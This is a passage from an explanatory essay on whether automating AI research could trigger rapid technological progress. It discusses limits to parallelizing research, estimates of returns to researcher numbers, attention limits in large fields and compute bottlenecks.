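Trammell himself thinks that switching from human to machine research could cause a large, one-time rise in the ceiling, because AI copies are easier to coordinate than people. That would make the initial jump larger, but the ceiling would still have to keep rising afterwards as the number of copies grew.

AI systems would also do research on coordination. If a million copies worked on better simulators, better ways to divide projects and better summaries of results, parallelization technology might improve as quickly as everything else. But this research has its own ceiling, because a new way of organising a million agents has to be tested with something like a million agents, and each test takes time. Testing software that manages agents is probably much quicker than testing a robot factory, though.

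A laboratory could also use efficiency gains to run AI researchers faster instead of running more of them, and the main limit would then be how long experiments take. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. If the first run took three months and each later run took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many runs would fit into 30 months. But if run times gradually approached a minimum of one week, there could never be more than one new generation a week. Unavoidable delays in communication between chips suggest that some minimum exists, although it may be only hours for models of today's size.

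Some advantages of AI researchers do not depend on how many there are. Trammell mentions that each copy may become more intelligent, and that AI researchers will presumably not leave to found competing companies. AI systems might also learn to exchange their internal states directly instead of writing, which would make coordination easier but would not shorten an experiment.

Davidson has criticised the model too. His strongest objections reportedly concern its use to predict when powerful AI will arrive, and apply less to its implications for the speed of progress afterwards. The two sides' views differ less than their equations do. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion in technology, but he objects that the usual evidence for one, and especially for its timing, leaves out how quickly the ceiling rises. In the illustration, that rate determines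 whether the explosion comes in 3.6 years or not at all.

### Why past growth reveals little about λ

If researchers become more numerous at a steady rate, technology also grows at a steady rate, and the ratio of the two rates is λ/β. Past growth therefore reveals this ratio much more clearly than it reveals λ by itself. The three rows below would all produce the same history, in which technology grows 1.5 times as fast as the number of researchers. They differ enormously after a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers and full automation, if there is no ceiling and software was doubling every six months before:

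| λ | β | Initial speed-up | Time until infinite progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 501 | Less than 2 days |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 63 | 3 weeks |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 8 | 11 months |

Only irregular changes in the number of researchers can separate λ from β, and the data on those changes are noisy. Promising fields also attract researchers, so a sudden arrival of newcomers may look like the cause of discoveries that would have happened anyway.

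The average λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' calculation is a reason to distrust the estimates. Taken literally, it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers can sometimes gain from having more colleagues, but a gain this large is hard to reconcile with any duplication of work. More likely, some of the gains attributed to researchers came from something else. Chan and colleagues note that computing grew quickly over the same period, and that some improvements, such as the transformer, help much more at large scale. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. If outsiders contributed and their numbers grew faster than the field's own, the count would understate how much the effort had grown.

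Studies of the wider economy usually find lower values. Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves (2020) combined many published estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to increasing research effort at any one time, which is consistent with the idea of stepping on toes. But these studies mostly compare countries, industries or firms, and they use crude measures of new ideas, such as patents or productivity. None of them covers a field whose workforce grew a thousandfold in a year.

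The best-known evidence on research productivity is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It also found that research productivity fell in agriculture and medicine. These results are strong evidence that progress needs ever more effort, but they do not show how much of the decline in productivity is due to duplication. If λ were 0.5, 18 times as many researchers would count as only about four times as many, and ideas would have become about four times harder to find, not 18.

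As the OECD explains, Bloom and colleagues calculate an effective number of researchers from research spending, which also pays for equipment and materials. An 18-fold increase in this number therefore includes better-equipped laboratories as well as more people. AI copies on a fixed stock of chips would get no such equipment, so λ for them could be lower than an estimate based on spending.

Experiments with AI agents could measure λ more directly. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for the same length of time. Each group would start from the same program, so ideas would be equally hard to find and only the number of agents would differ. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the ceiling rises. Applying the separability test to past speedrun records would add evidence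 about which improvements people could have found at the same time. The robot experiment was a small version of the first test, with only two team sizes.

### Larger fields and their most-cited papers

In some fields, more researchers might even slow the arrival of new paradigms. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Johan Chu and James Evans, 2021) studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already highly cited, and the list of the most-cited papers changed more slowly. New papers also became less likely ever to join that list.

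Chu and Evans attribute this to limited attention. Scientists cannot read the thousands of new papers in their field, so they rely on the ones everybody knows. Authors then present their work as an addition to those papers, so that busy reviewers and readers can see where it fits. So many new ideas also compete for attention that few get enough early readers to spread. Linnainmaa's description of backpropagation had a similar problem in the 1970s, though in a much smaller field.

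The explanation is plausible, but citations are an imperfect measure of progress. A field that has found a good framework will keep citing it and attract more people. Slow change among the most-cited papers could therefore be a sign of maturity. In machine learning, for instance, researchers have cited the transformer for years while models improved rapidly. The study is better evidence that large fields seldom replace their frameworks than that they make little progress within them.

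Reading would hardly constrain AI researchers at first. A field that publishes 100,000 papers a year, at 10,000 tokens each, produces a billion tokens a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, so reading a year of the field's papers once would take around a ten-thousandth of one day's capacity. An AI system could also read obscure papers as carefully as famous ones.

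But if every researcher reads everything, the amount of reading grows with the square of the number of researchers. Suppose a million copies each write a daily report of 1,000 tokens. If every copy read every report, they would together process a thousand trillion tokens a day. Even if reading a token took only a tenth as much compute as writing one, that would require ten times OpenAI's capacity. Somebody would have to choose what each copy reads, much as journal editors and the fame of certain papers guide what people read now. The same problem appeared on a small scale in the robot teams, where agents in larger teams spent more time summarising one another's work.

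Developers have a remedy that human science lacks, which is to train the next version of the model on everything the copies learned, so that all its copies start with that knowledge. This would avoid the limit on reading, though it requires a training run each time. It would not by itself make the copies consider unfamiliar ideas fairly. A million copies that share one view of what looks promising could resist abandoning an old paradigm more than a large human field would, even if they had read every paper against it.

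### Limits on computing for experiments

A shortage of chips can also make additional researchers useless, and forecasters often discuss it together with parallelization. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a common way to model it. If K is the computing available for experiments and L is research labour, both set to 1 today, and the two have equal weight, the pace of progress is

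(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that labour cannot fully replace computing. With ρ = −0.2 and the same chips as today, 100 times as much labour speeds up progress by a factor of 6, and a million times as much speeds it up by a factor of 24. No amount of labour can speed it up by more than a factor of 32.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated how well labour can replace computing, using data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two were good substitutes. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, each was of little use without the other. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, a software intelligence explosion would be impossible if the second model is right. It is unclear which model is right, because researchers can learn a lot, but not everything, from small experiments.

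In the formula above, a laboratory with ten times as many researchers and chips progresses ten times as fast. Under Trammell's ceiling, it might progress no faster, because the extra chips would let it run more experiments at once but would not let it finish any chain of experiments sooner. Faster chips would speed up progress in both cases.

Benjamin Jones models another limit in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the tasks that AI cannot do or does poorly. Better AI can remove this limit by learning those tasks. It can also relieve a shortage of computing by reducing how much each experiment needs, unless useful experiments have to grow fast enough to cancel the savings. Neither improvement would help with a step that has to wait for the previous step's result.
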